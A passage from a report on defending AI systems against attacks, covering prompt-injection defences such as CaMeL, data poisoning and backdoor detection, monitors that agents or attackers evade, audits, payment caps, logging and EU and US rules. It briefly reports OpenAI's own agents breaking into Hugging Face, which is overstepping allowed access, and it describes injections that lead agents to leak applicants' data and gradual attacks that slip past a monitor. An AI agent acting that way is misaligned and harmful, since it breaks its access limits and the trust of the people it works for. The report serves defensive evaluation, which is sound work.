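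More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes the picture harder to classify. If doubling s to 1 reduced pA to 0.7 and raised pB to 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52. The defender also has to run the model on many noisy copies to estimate these probabilities, so each decision takes more time and computation. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method typically certifies only some of the pictures in a test. They also describe formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network will behave but is hard to apply to large networks because it requires so much computation.

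Most real attacks fall outside such guarantees because attackers don't have to keep their changes small. The wigs and masks shown to ID.me greatly changed the image. A doctored payslip shows different figures from a genuine one, and a model that reads payslips should respond to different figures. Smoothing also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if a model already accepts a forged payslip, smoothing may certify that mistake. The size of a change is even less useful as a measure for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

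### Training and filters against prompt injection

Developers can also train language models to ignore injected text. *AgentSys* (2026) describes methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which put the user's request and the outside data in separate slots during training. The model learns to follow only the request, even if the data contains instructions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires retraining and a changed interface, which may be difficult for a customer who rents a closed model.

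*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested further training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The tests used the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. One round of training reduced the attack success rate from 4.24% to 0.91%, and a second reduced it to zero. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32% after the first round, then fell to 28% after the second. A model that fails most of its own tasks may also be unable to carry out an attacker's, so these low rates are only weak evidence of how well the training would protect more capable models.

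An input filter scans outside text and removes or rejects anything that looks like an instruction. Any operator can add one without retraining the model, but it may also remove material the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the AgentDojo benchmark, an undefended agent completed 60.9% of its tasks under attack, while an agent with a detector screening its inputs completed 32.0%. An agent that had the user's request repeated after the outside text completed 69.9%. AgentDojo somewhat understates what defended agents can do, because some of its injections overwrite information the agent needs for its task.

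Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and found that filters and other defences that look strong on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Attackers also have less need for text that looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use. In the Amazon benchmark, software that removed suspicious text was much less effective against false statements of fact than against direct requests.

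A filter can still be worth having. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injections in job applications, advises operators not to rely on filters, but recommends them as an extra layer that also gives human reviewers evidence to examine. It is useful for a recruiter to know that a CV contains hidden text, even if the filter misses hidden text in other CVs.

### Developers' own figures

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, described the model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for the preceding model, Fable 5, reports that attacks adapted to the model succeeded in 0.41% of coding tests, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus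 4.8.

The effect of repeated attempts is clearest in the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

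If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after only eight attempts. Some test scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and repeating a failed attack helped less than it would have if attempts were independent. An attacker who can choose the target will look for an easy one, so the average across scenarios may understate the danger to a particular product.

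OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, scored a perfect 1.000 against injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 against those through function calls, which let it use a developer's tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI explains in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.2 that its tests place known attacks in tool output. If the GPT-5.6 tests worked the same way, a new attack could still succeed despite the perfect score.

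These figures cannot be compared fairly across companies, because the companies used different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts. A buyer would learn more by attacking the finished agent in its actual workflow, with its tools and permissions in place.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to design the agent so that an injection can't add new actions, even if a model follows it. The best-known example is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose a caseworker asks the benefit office's agent to summarise an employer's letter and email her the summary. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and emails the result. A second model reads the letter but cannot use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks which information came from the letter, and can check each action against security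 rules before carrying it out.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to pay someone, only the second model reads that instruction, and the program has no payment step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

The design does not stop an injection from making the summary false. If the program approves claims whenever a letter confirms the dates of employment, a forged letter will also get a claim approved. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the program's existing paths but cannot add one.

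Researchers found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An injection in the applicant database did not change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

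Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that stops outside data from entering the instruction channel. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each combination of model and design. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none with the separate channels.

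Two older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

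On these figures alone, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the useful work it completes without improving security. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting every new wording of an attack, but a fixed set of attacks can't test this. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed.

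Copying only part of CaMeL's design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style control and another control, Progent, on agents that run computer commands. The CaMeL-style control had rules for blocking commands but lacked the full system that separates planning from reading. Across five models, neither control clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut task success by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. These results apply only to the versions built for the benchmark, but they give buyers a reason to ask which parts of CaMeL a product includes.

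### Keeping poisoned data out

Defences against data poisoning can begin before training. Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it, and access controls limit who can alter it. These measures help against an intruder who edits the benefit office's archive, but not against a false claim that was submitted through the normal form and approved, because its provenance is genuine.

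Filtering aims to remove training records that differ from the rest or make the model worse. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe leaves out a record if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This could catch crude poisoning but might miss a backdoor, which need not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Filters generally work better when poisoned records make up a large share of the data, but Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with a tiny share.

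Some defences limit how much damage each poisoned record can do. A developer can divide the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If a record always goes to the same part, one poisoned record can change at most one vote. If 80 models would refuse a claim and 20 would approve it, an attacker would need at least 30 poisoned records, each in a different part, to produce a tie. But the fraud ring in the earlier example leaves about 500 false approvals in the archive, far more than the vote can withstand. Dividing the data into more parts leaves each model with less to learn from.

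Developers can also inspect a finished model for backdoors. Many methods try to reconstruct the trigger, and they work best when the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in an image. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. An inspection that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

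Delaying training may be more practical. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Gmail's spam filter both kept learning from material supplied by the public. In 2016, users poisoned Tay through Twitter conversations in less than 24 hours, and around the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead the spam filter. The benefit office could leave approvals out of training until tax records confirm them, but its model would then be slower to learn about honest changes, such as a new payslip format.

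A digital signature on a model file lets a buyer confirm that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since. Smith and Ingram recommend using signatures or checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, and testing the model in an isolated environment before use. They also advise turning on safe loading to stop model files from running hidden code. This setting can have gaps because some software still loads older files unsafely. A buyer can't tell from a signature whether the supplier trained the model on poisoned data, and an attacker who steals the signing key can sign a malicious file.

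### Stopping injected video

To stop injected video, an identity check has to establish that the video came directly from the applicant's camera. It can inspect the phone for software that imitates a camera, or ask for movements that an attacker could not have predicted when preparing a video. In the World Economic Forum's review, most injection tools were unreliable against checks that combine these methods.

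There is less evidence for these measures than for detecting masks and photographs. A strict check of the phone may also reject genuine applicants who have old or unusual devices. A benefit office would need to offer these applicants another way to prove who they are, and fraudsters will use that alternative if it isn't secure.

### Conventional security

Four of the six attacks traced in the case reports relied mainly on intrusion. None of the defences for models would have stopped the theft of Drift's tokens or the takeover of Ray clusters, and the most useful measures against such attacks are much older than modern AI.

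Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do after fooling a model or stealing a password. An injection can't make an agent pay anyone if the agent has no access to the payment system, either directly or through another tool or account. The token stolen at Binance lacked narrow permissions.

Permissions can also depend on the task. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes Lockdown Mode, which limits or switches off risky features such as web browsing. An office could use a similar setting whenever an agent handles sensitive records, but the agent could not then look up an employer online.

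Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token, for example to one hour. The tokens stolen from Drift worked for at least ten days. Shorter lifetimes might not have been enough there, because the attackers had been inside Drift's cloud account and might have been able to collect new tokens. The supplier therefore also needs to protect the system that issues tokens.

Patching fixes known flaws, but only if the maker releases a patch. While Grok's data leak remained unpatched, the only protection was to avoid the feature. Until a patch is available, separating networks can help keep attackers from reaching vulnerable software. It would have kept them away from the Ray clusters that were left open to the internet.

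Checks on suppliers should cover what a supplier can access as well as how it protects itself. Before connecting a product like Drift, a customer could ask which records its tokens give access to, how long the tokens last and who can cancel them, then refuse access to records the product doesn't need. A questionnaire alone is weak protection, since a supplier can answer honestly and still be hacked.

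Researchers have rarely tested these controls the way they test defences for models. Nearly all the organisations with AI breaches in IBM's 2025 report lacked proper access controls, but nobody can calculate how much the controls reduced the risk without the same figure for organisations that had no such breach. Better evidence comes from investigators, who can often identify the open interface or excessive permission that an attacker used.

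### Matching measures to attacks

Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a filter on incoming email won't detect a false entry that is already in the agent's long-term memory. Chu sorted the research on agents into 28 combinations of system layer and timescale and found no published defence for seven of them, three of which had documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but an organisation that buys one strong defence is still exposed to attacks on other parts of the agent.

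The measures below only block attacks. Monitoring, audits and loss limits deal with attacks that get through.

| Measure | Route it helps block | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Crafted inputs with small changes | Good in laboratories, for the kinds of change used in training | Lower ordinary accuracy and much more computing |
| Randomised smoothing | Crafted inputs with small changes | Proof, but only within the radius | Many model runs for each decision |
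| Detection of injected video | Crafted inputs, such as false faces | Limited and mostly indirect | Some genuine users rejected |
| Training to ignore injected text | Prompt injection | Low success rates in some developers' tests, but repeated attempts can still succeed | Retraining, usually by the developer |
| Input filters | Prompt injection | Weak against attackers who adapt | Useful text removed and tasks left unfinished |
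| Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Prompt injection | Strong by design against added actions, weak against false facts | About 13 to 22 percentage points of task success in one test |
| Data provenance and filtering | Data poisoning | Fair against crude tampering, weak against small or well-disguised poisoning | Staff time and slower retraining |
| Signed models and safe loading | Intrusion through altered model files | Strong against changes after signing, none against earlier poisoning | Low, apart from managing keys and old files |
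| Narrow permissions | Intrusion and prompt injection | Strong by design, with support from case reports | Less convenient and less capable agents |
| Short-lived credentials | Intrusion with stolen tokens | Clear mechanism, few measurements | Work to renew and protect credentials |
| Patching and separated networks | Intrusion | Case reports of attacks through known or exposed weaknesses | Maintenance, interruptions and harder remote access |
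| Checks on suppliers | Intrusion and data poisoning | Case reports show the need, but little evidence on which checks work | Staff time and fewer suppliers to choose from |

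## Evaluations of measures that detect attacks sooner and limit losses

Some attacks will get past every measure meant to block them. Audits, test cases and alarms can reduce the harm by shortening the time these attacks go unnoticed. Caps, delays and second approvals limit what an attacker can take even before anyone notices the attack.

### Random audits and planted test cases

In many organisations, people review only what an automated monitor has flagged, so they never see what the monitor missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its own agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. A random audit can also select decisions the monitor missed, because every decision has the same chance of being chosen, however routine it looks.

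An audit still finds only what the auditors recognise. If clerks check 1,000 approvals, find three false claims and recognise 30% of the false claims they see, the sample probably contained about ten. The office needs to know the recognition rate to make that correction, and can measure it by planting test cases.

Other fields already use planted cases to test whether people catch problems. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto the X-rays that airport screeners are watching. US clinical laboratories must test samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, which would count the planted flaws that get past both the automated monitor and the human reviewers. Testing the whole chain matters because each stage misses some of the false decisions.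 If a monitor covers 95% of decisions and flags 90% of the false ones it sees, and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the chain catches about 60% of all false decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published such a test of the people who work behind AI monitors. Their employer, Apollo Research, tests monitors for AI companies, so it stands to benefit from more testing. But *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about its own field, calling human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard.

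Test cases are useless if they are too easy. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers. The models caught the early errors at once because they were so basic, and the researchers had to delete necessary information as well as insert mistakes to make harder ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors and spread them over several copies of each paper so that no copy looked unnaturally bad. It also included copies without planted errors to measure false alarms.

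Suppose the benefit office plants 100 forged claims of varying quality and its clerks recognise 30. The true recognition rate could plausibly be between 22% and 40%. If the office checks 1% of approvals, the expected loss before detection would be between $500,000 and $909,000. The expected loss could be even higher, because the test covers only forgeries the office thought of, and clerks who suspect a test look harder. The office also has to remove the planted claims before it pays them or uses them to retrain the model.

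### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

Checking a decision against an independent source can expose a forgery that nobody would spot by eye. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a traffic sign with older street photographs of the same place and takes a majority vote. The system resisted every attack in the evaluation, but it could also reject a genuine new sign at roadworks because the older photographs don't show it. For the benefit office, tax filings are good independent evidence but arrive late. A company register is faster to check, but a fraud ring can register a real company.

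For machines, physics can provide the independent check. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor for agents that order engine maintenance. A model uses sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use an engine has left. An attacker who can alter the readings can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look sound. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the monitor compares each estimate with recent ones it has accepted for the same engine. If the new estimate departs too far from them, the monitor passes the case to a person.

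The researchers tested the monitor on simulated data from 100 engines. Against one broad attack, which applied the same disturbance to all the sensor readings, it raised an alert before the first harmful order for every engine. A simpler check, which tested only whether the estimate fell within a plausible range, did not do so for any engine. In normal use, the monitor sent 2.7% of cases to a person.

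Even with early alerts, the attack led to needless urgent maintenance in 14.2% of the periods when an engine was healthy, because the simulation continued after the first alert. On a second set of engines, with more varied operating conditions, the monitor gave an early alert for only 54% of the engines attacked. The attack was also much weaker there and, without a monitor, would have caused needless maintenance in only 4.9% of healthy periods.

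An attacker who changed the estimates gradually did far better, causing false alarms (needless urgent maintenance) in 63.8% of healthy periods, and the monitor gave no early alert on any engine. The monitor added each estimate it accepted to the history it used to check the next one, much as a fraud ring's claims can gradually become part of the benefit office's normal daily figures.

The idealised attacker knew the monitor's settings and could steer the estimate freely within limits, so the 63.8% success rate is an upper bound for this test. Making the monitor more sensitive helped little. In a version with a shorter memory, raising the share of ordinary cases sent to people from 3.0% to 16.5% lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.8% to 77.5%. Comparing estimates with a human inspection every 25 cycles worked better, cutting the success rate from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections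 every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5% because the last inspection had become too old to reflect the engine's condition.

False alarms also cost less than missed failures. Arunkumar and colleagues put the cost of needless maintenance at $200 and of a missed failure at $50,000. The patient attacker made failing engines look healthy 22.1% of the time, whichever monitor was used and even when there was none.

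### Warnings while an agent is working

Some attacks on agents unfold over many steps, which gives a monitor time to react. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack on teams of agents through poisoned tools. Each tool added one encrypted piece of a hostile program to its normal results. Once the agents had finished, separate software assembled the pieces and ran the program.

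The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five small and medium-sized models, including 428 successful attacks. Their detector read each run step by step and flagged 99.5% of those attacks, typically with twelve steps left. It flagged fewer than 1% before the first planted piece arrived, when there was nothing to find. On runs with no planted pieces, the false-alarm rate was about 1%.

The false-alarm rate was 27.6% across all the runs the researchers labelled safe, but those included failed attacks, which an operator would want to know about. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 80% of these failed attacks. Even at the 1% rate, if one run in 10,000 were under attack, staff would deal with about 110 false alarms for each real one.

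The detector relied heavily on how odd the encrypted text looked. When the researchers rewrote the pieces as ordinary words, it caught 65.2% of the attacks, but it caught only 44.4% when it could not use the length of the text. The remaining steps were also useful only because the harm came after the run ended. An agent at the benefit office that sends money at its third step would leave much less time to intervene. The researchers used recorded runs and did not test whether a live system would stop in time.

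A developer can look for poisoned training data before releasing a model. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, tested a method for models that handle images and text. The developer trains a trial version, examines how it produces the first five tokens of its answer to each training example, and removes suspicious examples before training again. On the hardest attacks, which needed a trigger in both the image and the text, the backdoors still worked 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% and 71.8% after two earlier screening methods. The method requires access to the model's inner workings and some examples known to be clean, so a customer renting a closed model could not use it.

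### From alert to response

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to an incident into three delays: from the action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped two and a half hours after that. Instant detection would have saved 15 minutes at most. In another incident, the monitoring raised no alert, and OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither case involved an outside attacker, but the response to an attack would face the same delays.

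A surge of alerts can slow the response further. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff could review 50 a week, the queue would take almost two years to clear. Attackers can cause such a surge on purpose. In the engine tests, an attack designed to set off the monitor sent 96.1% of cases to people. The agent ordered nothing wrong, but staff had to do nearly all its work. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance how to handle cases that staff can't review in time, because approving them helps the attacker and holding them hurts honest users.

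### Caps that need no detection

A detector has to tell hostile inputs from honest ones, and an attacker can keep adjusting an input until the detector gets it wrong. In their survey, Gu and colleagues argue that an enforced budget avoids this problem. A cap on computing time, payments or actions applies to everyone who reaches it, so an attacker gains nothing by making an input look honest. The cap also restricts honest users whose requests are unusually large or difficult.

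*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on an image-recognition service in which a small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and sends difficult images to a larger, shared model. The attack altered images to make them look difficult, raising the share sent on from 46.3% to 99.9%, which could overload the shared model. Twelve methods of cleaning the images beforehand all failed once the attacker adapted. An attacker who can choose the images could also submit genuine ones that happen to be difficult, leaving no tampering to detect.

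In a simulation, capping each user's requests did little when the attackers spread their requests over 250 identities. Capping the combined requests of all users who had not logged in worked much better. Without any defence, 99% of honest requests to the shared model finished within about 1.7 seconds. The full set of caps cut that time to 85 milliseconds.

But with the total cap, the system also refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without a login, up from 2.8%. Those users got the small model's answer instead, and the estimated accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. That may be acceptable for a free photo service, but a benefit office that refused half its honest claimants would do more harm than many fraud rings do.

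The cap also has to apply before the step it is meant to limit. The survey gives the example of an object detector that caps how many objects it reports, which does not limit the work of finding them. Likewise, a payment cap has to block the transfer itself, rather than be checked against the next day's accounts. Caps on individual accounts may not be enough either, since an attacker can stay under each one and still take a large total.

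### Delays, second approvals and shutdown

Delaying an irreversible step gives staff time to cancel it. If the benefit office held each new payment for three days, it could cancel the last 36 false payments when it blocked the ring, saving $72,000, but every honest claimant would wait three days longer for a first payment. A delay helps more where money moves as quickly as it did at Binance. A one-day hold on unusually large transfers might have prevented most of the loss there, provided the attackers could not use the stolen credentials to switch it off.

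A second check helps only if it uses information the attacker hasn't corrupted. Arunkumar and colleagues added one that compared the agent's order with a fixed rule based on sensor readings. It stopped all 300 attempts to change the urgency of maintenance through planted text, because the text could not alter the sensors. But when the attacker altered the sensors, adding only this check raised the attack's success rate from 54% to 88%, because the agent had sometimes cautiously ordered an inspection and the check overruled it based on the false readings. Similarly, a clerk confirming an employer's letter should call the number in an official register, not the one on the letter.

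Automatic shutdown can stop an attack at night or on a weekend, when nobody is there to respond, but attackers can also exploit it. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack that used robots' safety rules to make them halt in up to 98.3% of attempts.

Restarting safely also takes planning. OpenAI reported an outage, unrelated to any attack, in which a protective circuit breaker paused some of the operations that allocate computing power. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and all the changes ran at once when the pause ended. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. After a shutdown, the benefit office should recheck the waiting claims before releasing payments.

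While the model is off, staff have to decide claims themselves. At ten minutes a claim, 1,200 claims a day would take 25 clerks working eight hours each. An office without that many trained staff could put the most urgent claimants first, or pay small advances and settle the rest later. Staff need to rehearse either plan, because clerks who have not decided a claim for years will be slow and make mistakes.

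### What each measure saves the benefit office

In the earlier example, the ring gets 12 false claims approved a day, at $2,000 each. Staff check 1% of approvals, recognise 30% of the false claims they see, and take 14 days to block the attack. Suppose the office limits automatic approvals for each newly registered employer, and this reduces the ring's approved claims to six a day.

| Measure | Loss before detection | Loss during the response | Total |
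|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $667,000 | $336,000 | $1,003,000 |
| Daily cap that halves the ring's pace | $667,000 | $168,000 | $835,000 |
| Response in 2 days instead of 14 | $667,000 | $48,000 | $715,000 |
| Audit of 5% of approvals instead of 1% | $133,000 | $336,000 | $469,000 |
| All three | $133,000 | $24,000 | $157,000 |

The cap saves little because random checks take longer to catch a slower ring. It would save far more against a fast attack. A ring that got 500 claims approved a day would take $14 million during a 14-day response without the cap, compared with $168,000 with it. If the office had no audits and waited six months for tax records, the cap would halve the $4.3 million loss.

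These figures assume that the ring learns the limit and stays under it. If it kept sending 12 claims a day and clerks checked the six over the limit, the cap would expose the attack as well as slow it down, because the clerks would expect to recognise almost two of the six on the first day.

The higher audit rate saves $534,000, more than any other single measure. It adds about 48 checks a day, which would fill one clerk's working day at ten minutes each. At $60,000 a year for that clerk, the savings would cover the cost if one such ring attacked about every nine years. That estimate depends on the assumed 30% recognition rate.

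### Logs, rollback and repair

After the attack is stopped, the office still has to correct its past decisions. By then the ring has had about 500 false claims approved over 42 days, among roughly 51,000 approvals. Rechecking all the approvals at ten minutes each would take about 8,500 hours. If the office had logged each employer's registration date, it could recheck only the 2,000 or so approvals that name new employers, which would take 336 hours.

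Looking at the payslips again would not be enough, because clerks who recognise 30% of the forgeries would find 150 and miss 350. The staff need other evidence, such as confirmation from the employers, and records that show how each decision came about:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The original upload and the figures the software read from it | Whether someone doctored the document or the software misread it |
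| The model version, score and approval threshold | Whether retraining or a changed setting affected the decision |
| Any reference documents the model looked up | Which other decisions relied on a poisoned document |
| Each step an agent took, with its inputs, tool calls and approvals | When hostile text arrived and what the agent did next |
| Who reviewed the decision, and how | Whether a person saw the error and missed it |
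| The true outcome and the date it became known | How often the system errs and how long errors stay hidden |
| Changes to accounts, permissions, data and model files | When an intruder may have arrived |

Fernandez Arias and colleagues could measure how early their warnings came because they had logged every agent's steps and when each hostile piece arrived. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records of their own research. For random samples of AI-generated work, they would record what kind of review each item received, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and how long it took to find them.

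The office should save the model's output as well as its input, because a second run may not produce the same output. It should also keep the logs where an intruder on the main system can't alter them, and for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden. Ninety days would be too short for intruders like those who used BRICKSTORM. But an archive of payslips and identity papers is worth stealing, so the office should restrict access and delete documents it no longer needs.

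Rollback means replacing a damaged model with an earlier version. To do this, the office needs saved copies of its models and training data, and a reliable date for the start of the attack. A 42-day attack spans at least one monthly retraining, so the latest version may have been trained on the ring's claims. A version trained before the attack won't have this problem, but it may handle newer payslip formats badly. It will also still accept the doctored payslips that got through at the start of the attack, so the office has to block those separately.

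The staff can then correct the false records in the training archive, retrain the model and test it on the ring's payslips before putting it back into use. They also need to look for honest claims that the poisoned model may have wrongly refused. Those claimants may not have appealed, so the office should reopen their cases without waiting for complaints.

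## Laws, standards and audits

Laws are starting to require some of these checks and records. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. If the benefit office were in the EU, its scoring model would count as high-risk because a public authority uses it to decide who gets benefits. A face check that only confirms a claimed identity would not count, even though the Shanghai invoice fraudsters fooled such a check. The model that summarises letters might also be exempt, since the Act excludes some systems that do only preparatory work. An attacker could then influence a high-risk decision through a model that the high-risk rules don't cover.

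### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is weak, since training did not stop doctors from following bad advice. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch.

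The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but that last description is broad enough to include it. Suppliers of systems that keep learning while in use must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement might cover false approvals that return as training data.

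Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security but gives no figure. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and intend their analysis to help the people writing the standards.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists competent human oversight, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. At the benefit office, the duty to suspend use could reduce losses during the response.

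Six months is a short time to keep logs, because the office's first tax records arrive after about that long. The office could legally delete the logs of the earliest false claims just as it learned that they were false. Even this minimum may be hard to meet. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

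### Later dates and old systems

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company could keep using an old system indefinitely, and a supplier could go on selling new copies of it. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid a redesign, even one that would make the product harder to attack.

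Under the amendments, the Commission will also no longer set a common template for suppliers' plans to monitor products after they go on sale. It will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Suppliers can tailor their plans more easily, but regulators will find it harder to compare them.

### When the reporting clock starts

Suppliers must report "serious incidents" to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets three deadlines:

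| Incident | Latest report after the supplier or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems start later, so it probably applies to few or no systems before December 2027.

All three deadlines run from the day somebody becomes aware of the incident. Suppose one benefit office finds the ring after 28 days through random checks, while another, which does no checks, finds it after six months through tax records. If each office reports 15 days after its discovery, both meet the deadline, although the second has paid the ring for more than six times as long. The second office may have breached its duty to monitor, but a regulator would have to show that its monitoring was inadequate,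 which is much harder than showing that a report was late.

Other reporting deadlines also start when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products in general, requires manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. US rules generally require makers of medical devices to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused within 30 days of becoming aware of it.

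Reports can still protect other users of the same model. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists detecting risks early and enabling quick action among the aims of Article 73. But if fifty offices share the flaw and the first to find it waits the full 15 days to report it, the ring could take up to $18 million in that time.

Article 73 gives a supplier that wants to experiment with repairs one incentive to report sooner. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate by altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

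### Rules for US federal agencies

The nearest American equivalent is the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It governs only federal agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no rights. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. A system stays in this category even if a person approves each decision.

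The memorandum is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies rely on it to detect benefit fraud or to control access to benefits through face checks.

For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and collect feedback. Monitoring must cover harm to security as well as performance, and it includes periodic human review "where feasible". The memorandum doesn't specify how often these reviews take place or how many decisions they cover.

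Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

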